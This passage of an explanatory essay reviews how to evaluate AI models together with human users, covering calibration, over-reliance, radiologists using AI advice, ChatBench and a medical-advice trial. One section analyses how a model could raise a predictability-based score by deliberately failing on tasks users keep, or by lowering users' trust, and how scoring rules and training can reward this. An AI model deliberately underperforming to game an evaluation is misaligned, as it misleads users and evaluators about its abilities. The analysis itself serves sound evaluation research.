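Pacchiardi and colleagues use programs instead of recruiting people to predict a model's success from the text of a question. For each model and predictor, they report the largest share of questions that the predictor can keep while the model's error rate on them stays below 5%, 10% or 20%. This share directly measures how much a user could safely hand over. They tested 41 models with 12 predictors each, and most predictors did little better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The share of questions kept fell sharply at the 10% and 5% limits,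 and the ranking of model-predictor pairs changed with the limit. These figures depend on the predictors as much as on the models, and a person who knows her own job might predict better or worse.

### Whether a model could gain by looking worse

A model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it would get the top score if models were judged on predictability alone, so they combine predictability with accuracy. Normalised weighted generalized accuracy also gives that model a perfect score if nobody trusts it.

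A capable model can exploit this without failing at everything. In the first row of the table, the owner hands over two emails and keeps four that the model could also have answered well. If the model deliberately failed on those four, she wouldn't notice and would still earn 6 points. The model's score would rise from 0.78 to 1, because it would now fail on every email she kept.

A model can also score higher by making people trust it less. If the estimated belief in GPT-4 fell from 63% to 30% on every question and its answers stayed the same, its score would rise from 0.38 to 0.69 at the 99% threshold but fall from 0.57 to 0.40 at the 50% threshold. When people trust a model equally on every question, lowering that trust raises its score if its accuracy is below the threshold. This isn't necessarily gaming the score, since a warning about a model that is right three times in four is useful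 to someone who needs 99% certainty.

Hiding an ability can also help users. If the second model in the earlier mathematics example had declined all calculus, its user would have given it only the arithmetic and done as well as the first model's user. That is an improvement when wrong answers do serious harm. Counting the user's points distinguishes this case from the deliberate failures on the emails, which improve the score without helping her.

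The choice of scoring rule also affects the incentive to fail on purpose. Damani and colleagues, who studied rewards for training a model to state its own confidence, prove that adding the Brier score to a reward for correct answers still favours the answer most likely to be right. Because the logarithmic score's penalties have no limit, adding it instead can give a model a higher reward for choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and saying so. In their main experiment, accuracy was slightly lower with the Brier term (62.1%) than without it (63.0%).

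The same arithmetic applies if the reward uses the user's belief b instead of the model's confidence. With the Brier score, a right answer gets 1 − (1 − b)², which is never negative, and a wrong one gets −b², which is never positive, so a model can't raise its reward on any single question by failing on purpose. With the logarithmic score, it can whenever the user's belief is below about 27%. At a belief of 10%, a right answer gets −1.3 and a wrong one −0.1. Neither rule prevents a model from failing on one question to change what the user expects on the next.

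To fail where people expect it to, a model would have to recognise what people find hard. Lugoloobi and Russell's results suggest that many models encode this information, though they may not use it. A model could also help users by declining tasks it would get wrong, but it would have to know its own limits, and the evidence that models do is weaker. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of solving 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. All of them overestimated their success rate, although most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. The models answered without a reasoning phase, so newer systems may be better at judging their own abilities.

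If a developer trained a model to maximise weighted generalized accuracy at a high threshold, training would reinforce whatever raised the score, including failures on tasks that users were never going to hand over, even if the model planned none of this. Developers mostly have the opposite commercial incentive, since they earn money when people use their models. A firm that buys AI for its staff may have different interests. In Qi and Wang's theory, workers who underrate the AI produce less in total but also start fewer projects with it. Because the firm pays for the AI on each project, its profit can rise, so it may have little reason to correct the workers' low opinion.

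## Deciding whether to accept an answer

The business owner has asked the model to answer a client's email, and it has written a draft. When she chose the task, she had to guess how well the model would do it. Now she can read the draft, but she may still not know whether its delivery date is right. She can send the draft, check it first or write her own reply.

### Calibration and discrimination

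A reviewer's judgement of drafts can be good in two ways. Calibration means that her stated confidence matches the share of drafts that are correct. Discrimination means that she gives higher confidence to correct drafts than to wrong ones. If she gives each of 100 drafts a 70% chance of being right, and 70 of them are right, she is perfectly calibrated. But she gave the right and wrong drafts the same confidence, so she can't tell which 30 to hold back.

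Her assistant reads the same drafts and gives 60% to every good one and 50% to every bad one. He is poorly calibrated, too pessimistic about the good drafts and too generous to the bad ones, but he separates the two perfectly. If the firm sent only drafts he rated at least 90% likely to be right, he would send none.

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence ratings. For each group, they find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This calibration error is 0 for the owner and 0.43 for her assistant. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or AUROC, which here compares the ratings of right and wrong answers. It is 0.5 for the owner, the same as guessing, and 1 for her assistant. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), however, uses "calibration"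 for what most of the literature calls discrimination.

### What people learn from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs, which users don't normally see. The 301 participants, all US residents, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

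| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
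| AUC: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People who read the models' usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence separated the two much better, so the explanations left out useful information. The calibration gap was large for the two older models but only about 2 points for GPT-4o mini.

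People mostly trusted the models too much, though the choice of questions may have contributed. To cover all levels of model confidence evenly, the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. A participant who knew roughly how well chatbots usually do at trivia would therefore have seemed to trust the model too much. The discrimination gap is more reliable evidence because the AUC doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers.

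In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence in the answers rose with the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Both are low because the wording in these experiments didn't depend on how confident the model was. Asking a model to express doubt could also change the content of its explanation. In one example, GPT-3.5 had chosen the correct answer, A, but ended its "not sure" explanation by giving D as the correct answer.

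The results for matched wording in the table come from a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from the second set where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new participants. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which is lower than the 0.694 for the chosen cut-offs but still higher than the 0.589 for the usual explanations.

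The matched wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They accepted the model's answer in 82% of cases across these experiments. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can look it up, ask someone or do without it, and these participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

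These models are now old, but the problem with explanations isn't limited to them. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, explanations can lead people to accept more advice, both right and wrong, without improving the results that people and AI achieve together. Citing sources can help people reject wrong answers.

### Asking the model how sure it is

If a model could reliably flag its own mistakes, the owner could send the confident drafts and check only the rest. The simplest way to get such a flag is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests this with 15 frontier models on 200 questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated-random baseline. But two models beat the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly separated its right answers from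 its wrong ones. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better.

A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be on other tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to infer an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Sending only the low-confidence answers to a person for review would have misdirected that person's attention. This is one narrow task, but a user with an unusual task has no calibration score that would show whether the model has the same problem there.

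*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. In one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answers appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's. The owner might therefore get a less inflated rating by pasting the draft into a new conversation as her own work, although the models in this test were generally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

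The percentage a model gives as its confidence may mostly reflect how likely the model is to keep its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models the chance to withdraw answers. In all 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, they withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. In 15 of the 16, stated confidence predicted whether the model would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

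The owner would save even more time if the model could predict failure before starting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* finds every model overconfident about Python tasks and also tests how models decide when failure costs money. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its failures perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

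The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high. After seeing its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its decisions, and its profits stayed near zero. Where profits improved, this was mostly because the model took fewer contracts. It got only slightly better at telling which ones it would complete successfully.

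To test longer jobs, the researchers gave ten model set-ups 499 software-repair tasks and asked them after every step to estimate their chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only four of the ten set-ups were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first step. Models with a reasoning phase did no better than the others. For the models tested, an agent's confidence at the end of a long job wasn't a good reason to skip checking its work. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and later models may have improved.

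Training can make a model's stated confidence more useful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), among the answers a model gave with at least 70% confidence, the share that were correct rose from 24% before training to 78% after. So developers can fix part of the problem by changing how they train models to report confidence.

### What it costs to filter out errors

It is less clear whether better training could let models catch nearly all their errors. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUCs for models' confidence mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 and almost perfect calibration that gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions by withholding its least confident answers,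 the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. That share would be about 28% with an AUC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only with an AUC of 0.95 or more.

If the owner used such a model for 100 emails, it would write 75 good drafts and 25 bad ones. The filter would let through 36 good drafts and 5 bad ones. She would have to deal with the other 59 emails herself, although the model had written good drafts for 39 of them.

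The 5% is a share of all 100 emails. Of the 41 drafts that get through, 5 are bad, or 12%, so a filter that looks strict as a share of all questions can let through more errors than users expect. If she wanted at most 5% of the drafts she receives to be bad, the simulated model would have to withhold about 97% of its good ones, based on a rough calculation from the distributions in the paper's appendix. That figure depends heavily on how many errors the simulation places among the most confident answers, so it may be quite different for a real model.

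Yona and colleagues suggest that the model should instead give its doubtful answers and say that they are doubtful. Its wording should match how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again. Matching consistency should be easier than knowing whether the answer is true, because consistency depends only on the model. They found that current models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of this match, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency. Even with a perfect match, a model would confidently state a mistake that it makes every time, and the owner would still have to decide what to do with a draft marked "I'm not sure about the date".

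### Radiologists with good advice

People can also make poor use of advice when they know the level of confidence attached to it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was a 2019 classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed list of findings, not a general-purpose model. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

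The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

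log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from one's own reading.

The odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times as common its prediction is among patients with the finding as among those without it. If this term counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading, ideal use of both sources means b = d = 1. The model that fitted best had a weight of b = 0.26 on the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, then sees a prediction that is six times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't. If the prediction is independent of what she has seen, she should raise her estimate to 60%. With the estimated weights, she would raise it to only 32%.

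Underweighting the AI can't by itself explain the harm. Someone who moves in the right direction after good advice, but not far enough, still does better on average than without it. The researchers found that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, and the same shadow leads the AI to give a probability of 40%, she shouldn't count it twice. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while ideal use of the information would have lowered them. The business owner would make the same mistake if she thought a draft confirmed a price that she and the model had taken from the same outdated list.

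Results varied widely around these averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The specialists' combined opinion may not always be the correct diagnosis, but the results were similar under several other definitions of a correct diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. People would then use the AI's prediction for each case to decide whether to deploy it there, instead of having a radiologist decide whether to accept its advice.

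### What an evaluation should record

The simplest measure of acceptance is how often people follow the model, but it doesn't show whether they were right to. Suppose the model writes 75 good drafts and 25 bad ones, and two users each accept 80. One accepts 60 good drafts and 20 bad ones, which is 80% of each kind, so she isn't telling good drafts from bad. The other accepts 73 good drafts and 7 bad ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two finer measures: how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and how far they move towards it on a numerical scale. Both have the same weakness unless the evaluator reports them separately for right and wrong advice.

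*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An evaluation needs to count both, because a warning that makes people more suspicious of all advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

To count the wrong answers people accept, the evaluator has to know which answers are wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted realistic errors in a model's responses and looked for them in people's final answers. This gives a clean measure of over-reliance, but planting many errors changes how much checking is worthwhile. Someone who rarely checks a model that is wrong 1% of the time may be behaving sensibly, but the same habit would look careless in a study where the model is wrong 30% of the time.

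It also helps to know what people would have answered without the model. Asking them first is easy, but it makes them think about the question before they see the advice, which they might not do at work. For part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had the same radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart, to give them time to forget the cases.

The evaluator should also record whether people checked an answer, how long checking took and whether they found any error. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse. In the radiology experiment, the AI's predictions made radiologists about 4% slower at reading a case but no more accurate on average.

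How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes. The table uses the 100 emails and the filter from the simulation above, with the payoffs from the earlier email example: 1 point for a good reply from the model, −1 for a bad one and 0.5 for one the owner writes herself. It is based on the assumptions that a check always reveals whether a draft is good and that she rewrites every bad one she finds.

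| What the owner does | Points if a check costs 0.1 | If it costs 0.3 | If it costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every draft unchecked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Writes every reply herself | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sends the 41 confident drafts, writes the other 59 replies herself | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Sends the 41 confident drafts, checks the other 59 | 74.1 | 62.3 | 50.5 |
| Checks every draft | 77.5 | 57.5 | 37.5 |

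When checking takes little effort, she should check every draft and ignore the model's confidence. If each check deducts 0.3 points, she should check only the doubtful drafts, even though 5 bad replies will reach clients. If checking a draft takes as much effort as writing a reply, she should throw the doubtful drafts away, including the 39 good ones. In the last two cases, she would score worse on an evaluation that counted only wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, even though she made the best choice available.

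One kind of mistake can also be much worse than the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore allow each radiologist to have separate weights for false alarms and missed findings. If missing a finding is four times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should recommend treatment or follow-up whenever the probability of the finding is above 20%, so simply counting wrong decisions would make a careful radiologist look worse than she is. For the business owner, how bad a mistake is depends on the email. She might send a thank-you note after a glance but spend ten minutes checking a quote, so the evaluator should record how bad each kind of mistake is for each kind of email.

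## Measuring what a person and a model achieve together

A team evaluation, also called a centaur evaluation after the half-human, half-horse creature, scores what a person and a model achieve together. If the business owner sends her clients 100 replies and 90 are good, the clients won't care whether the model wrote them well or she caught its mistakes. To interpret the team's score, a researcher also needs scores for the person alone and the model alone.

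Uplift is the difference between the joint result and the person's own. A harder test is whether the pair does better than either the person or the model alone, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call synergy in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. A pair can show uplift without synergy. In an experiment they describe, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. The uplift was 14 points, but the AI was more accurate alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%, so the pair beat both.

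The right comparison depends on the alternatives. If the owner could let the model send its replies unread, she should ask whether her involvement improves them. A hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor, for legal or safety reasons, needs to know the uplift, which is how much better the doctor does with the model than alone. A person working "alone" should be allowed whatever they would otherwise use, which may include a search engine or a colleague's advice.

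### Benchmark questions with a user in between

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured all three scores on the same 396 MMLU questions, which covered mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics and moral scenarios. Participants from Prolific first answered a few questions alone. They then answered nine more with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. One group went directly to the chatbot, while the other answered each question alone first. Everyone received $5, plus 10 cents for each right answer.

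Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could not paste the question in. The full dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilots. The results below come only from the main study, for which the researchers recruited 650 people.

The researchers also tested each model alone, 50 times per question. In the benchmark's usual format, the model may reply only with the letter of its chosen answer. In the researchers' free-text format, the model receives the question and the options and may respond in any form, and GPT-4o then extracts the answer.

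| Model and subject | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Together, directly to AI | Together, own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
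| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Llama, high school maths | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

Accuracy in the letter-only format differed from user-AI accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. It was lower in eight of the ten rows, probably because a model that has to reply with one letter can't work through the problem first. The free-text format reduced the average difference to 10 points. With GPT-4o, free-text accuracy was higher than user-AI accuracy in every subject except moral scenarios.

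People with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone in mathematics and physics, but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama roughly matched Llama alone in mathematics and did much better than it on moral scenarios, where people alone did best. The pair sometimes scored higher than both the person and the model alone, but its lead over the better of the two was never statistically significant.

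The gap between the models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points in the free-text test, but people using GPT-4o led people using Llama by only 9 points if they went directly to the AI and by 5 if they answered first. Some of the shrinkage was probably luck, because the participants who got Llama were about 3 points better on their own, averaged over the five subjects. GPT-4o's lead in uplift was about 12 and 9 points, respectively, which is still less than half the gap in the free-text test. This smaller gap could affect a choice between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone.

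Averages can hide differences on individual questions, so Chang and colleagues also compared accuracy question by question. The correlation between free-text accuracy and user-AI accuracy was 0.45 for one group and 0.46 for the other. Each question had only a few user-AI answers, which lowers the correlation, but the researchers calculated that it would still have been 0.88 to 0.94 if the underlying distributions were identical. A formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with user-AI accuracy.

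### Why the pair did worse than the model

To find the causes, the researchers had GPT-4o label the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern implicitly assumed in a benchmark, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, gets an answer from the model and submits it.

They then looked at questions that a model always got right alone but that people using it got wrong. Usually these people never received the correct answer, so ignoring good advice can't explain most of the errors. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message didn't closely restate the question. Often it was a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem.

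Users also corrected some of the models' errors. In nearly half of the cases where people correctly answered a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time, the model had given the user the right answer, so asking differently seems to have helped. In others, the user overruled a wrong answer, which happened more often with Llama. Overall, the group that answered before consulting the AI corrected 54% of its wrong answers afterward and changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones.

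The ban on pasting probably made the loss larger than it would be in some ordinary work. Chang and colleagues defend the ban on the grounds that people usually have their own questions in their heads, not in a document. That is true of someone wondering why a client has gone quiet. But the owner can paste in a client's email, and then the free-text result is a better guide to the answer she will get, although it doesn't show whether she will accept that answer.

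### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK assessed descriptions of everyday medical problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read two scenarios and, for each one, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice.

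One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers. Participants in these groups had to consult their model at least once per scenario. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
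|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

These models gave people no uplift over their usual sources. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group, which used its usual sources, chose the right course of action about as often. It did significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds, or a success rate of roughly 45%.

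The table shows that information was lost both when users described the scenario and when they wrote their answers. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when a user described it. People then left many of the right suggestions out of their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed, 39% were relevant, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance.

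Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 95% to about a third may overstate how much ability was lost. A response counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many possibilities had an advantage over participants, who listed 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem if both groups wrote lists of similar length. Participants also received a flat fee of £2.25 to read about an invented patient, and someone with a frightening headache of their own might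 describe it more fully or less clearly.

The data are from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users would do better too. In their own data, benchmark scores predicted users' success poorly. They tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

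This trial found a smaller uplift than ChatBench partly because the baselines differed. Chang and colleagues asked participants not to use outside tools, so they compared using a chatbot to using nothing, while Bean and colleagues compared it to using a search engine and the health service's website. The second comparison is closer to what a health service would need to know before offering patients a chatbot.

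### When two are better than the better one

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare experiments with different scales, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the usual spread of results. The pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals preferred to publish studies in which AI helped. They found no such signs for the second comparison.

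When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the difference between the hotel review and bird tasks.

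If this pattern holds for today's models, then as AI improves, people will more often do better with a model than on their own, but worse than the model on its own. But the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from fixed options, as in image classification. For tasks in which people created something, such as text or pictures, the average was 0.19 in favour of the pair. This wasn't significantly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the average for decisions. Much of what people do with a general-purpose model is closer to creation, so the negative average may be a poor guide to how well they will do with one.

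The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials and no practice.

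When the AI explained its advice and participants got this feedback, the pair tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations alone do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the uncertainty range for the positive estimate includes zero, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The business owner gets some feedback when clients complain about wrong prices, but it is slow and she never hears about many of the errors.

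### What assigning the task leaves out

In all of these studies, researchers chose the tasks. In ChatBench and the medical trial, participants also had to consult the model. The results therefore depend on how people ask and whether they accept the model's answer, but not on whether they would have chosen to use it.

In terms of the earlier formulas, a team evaluation measures

user-AI accuracy = Σ p(x) · u(x, f),

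where u(x, f) is the chance that a person using model f gets task x right. It replaces the model's own result t with the joint result u, but keeps the fixed weights p(x). Human-deployed performance does the opposite, replacing p with people's choices h and keeping t.

Suppose a study gives the owner 50 thank-you notes and 50 price quotes to write. Alone, she writes 45 good ones of each kind. With the model, she writes 49 good notes but only 35 good quotes, because she misses some wrong prices. If she has to use the model for everything, she writes 84 good emails instead of 90, an uplift of −6. If she were free to choose and used it only for the notes, she would write 94. If she misjudged it and used it only for the quotes, she would write 80. The same model, used with the same skill, could therefore raise her total by 4 or lower it by 10 depending on where she chose to use it, but the study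 would report only the −6.

Compulsory use is sometimes realistic. Some proponents see chatbots as a "new front door" to healthcare, and if a health service made one the first point of contact, nearly everyone would have to use it. The trial by Bean and colleagues is good evidence about that policy, but weaker evidence about people who already choose to ask chatbots about their symptoms, because they may be better at it than the average participant or may ask about different problems. Studying that choice requires experiments in which people select their own tasks.

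### Computing and human time as inputs

Two published proposals would make team evaluation a routine part of testing models. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that tests without people steer developers towards replacing human workers, and that tests with people would reward models for being helpful and easy to understand. Their project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, requires such a test to define who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. Recording the conversations is optional but helps to explain failures. Defining what each side can see and do matters because a small interface rule, such as ChatBench's ban on pasting, can change what the test measures.

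Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow the idea of a production function from economics, where it relates a firm's output to its capital and labour:

Y = f(K, L).

Here Y is the pair's performance, K is the amount of computing, measured for example in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and L is minutes of human time. Each model has its own function f. Y is the person's performance alone when K is zero and the model's alone when L is zero. An evaluator can also report how much performance rises with each extra minute of human time or each extra token.

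The 100 emails from the previous section show what the time variable adds. The model writes 75 good drafts and 25 bad ones, and marks 59 drafts as doubtful, including 20 of the bad ones. Suppose the owner takes one minute to check a draft and five to write a reply. Suppose also that she recognizes every bad draft she checks and that her own replies are always good.

| Her time | Good replies without the model | Good replies with the model |
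|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75 |
| 159 minutes: checks the doubtful drafts and rewrites the bad ones | 31 | 95 |
| 225 minutes: does the same for all the drafts | 45 | 100 |
| 500 minutes | 100 | 100 |

A study with no time limit would find 100 good replies with or without the model, so it would report no uplift. With a limit of 225 minutes, the uplift is 55 replies. Her time also becomes less productive as she spends more of it. The first 159 minutes add one good reply for every 8 minutes, and the next 66 add one for every 13.

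However, an experienced lawyer and a student would get very different results from an hour with the same model, so a function estimated with one group may not apply to another. The lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, and the proposal is so far mostly a design.

### Three tiers of testing

Kulveit and colleagues propose a more gradual approach with three tiers. Developers would use standalone benchmarks to screen models for basic ability, then simulated users to try out ways of working together, and finally real participants for models close to release. For the last tier, they suggest measuring both the quality of the work and what people get out of the collaboration, including what they learn and whether they feel in control.

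A proposed first test in software engineering would use real problems from open-source projects. It would compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with an AI in real time, and a person and an AI taking turns. Researchers would count the problems solved, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI. They would also test people without the AI before and after the session to see whether using it had improved or weakened their own skills.

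The studies above support keeping standalone tests. Without the models' scores on the full scenarios, Bean and colleagues couldn't have told whether their participants failed because the models lacked medical knowledge or because people and models communicated badly. The two problems need different solutions. A standalone test is also the right one when nobody will check the output, as with the program that sorts invoices.

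Developers can also improve standalone tests without recruiting participants. In ChatBench, letting the model answer in its own words halved the average gap between its standalone score and the score people achieved with it. A better answer format couldn't remove the rest of the gap.

### Cost, reproducibility and changing models

Payments to participants can be small, although the most common objection to testing with people is that it costs too much. The 650 participants in ChatBench's main study each received $5 plus a bonus of up to $1.30, for a total of between $3,250 and about $4,100. The 1,298 participants in the medical trial received about £2,900 in total. These sums leave out platform fees and the researchers' time, and studies of doctors or lawyers cost far more. Kulveit and colleagues propose that research groups share platforms and recruitment, and run full tests only on models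 about to be released.

Delay is a bigger problem than payment. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three models with newer ones. A company can move faster by giving different models to different users of its own product and comparing the results, one of the methods Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest. But outside researchers rarely have that option.

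Researchers can reuse some of the human data to test new models. Chang and colleagues have released their conversations, so a researcher could send the users' opening messages to a new model and see how often it answers the intended question or asks for the missing number. That would test the step where most of the errors arose. It wouldn't show how people would respond to the new model's answers, and people may ask differently as they gain experience.

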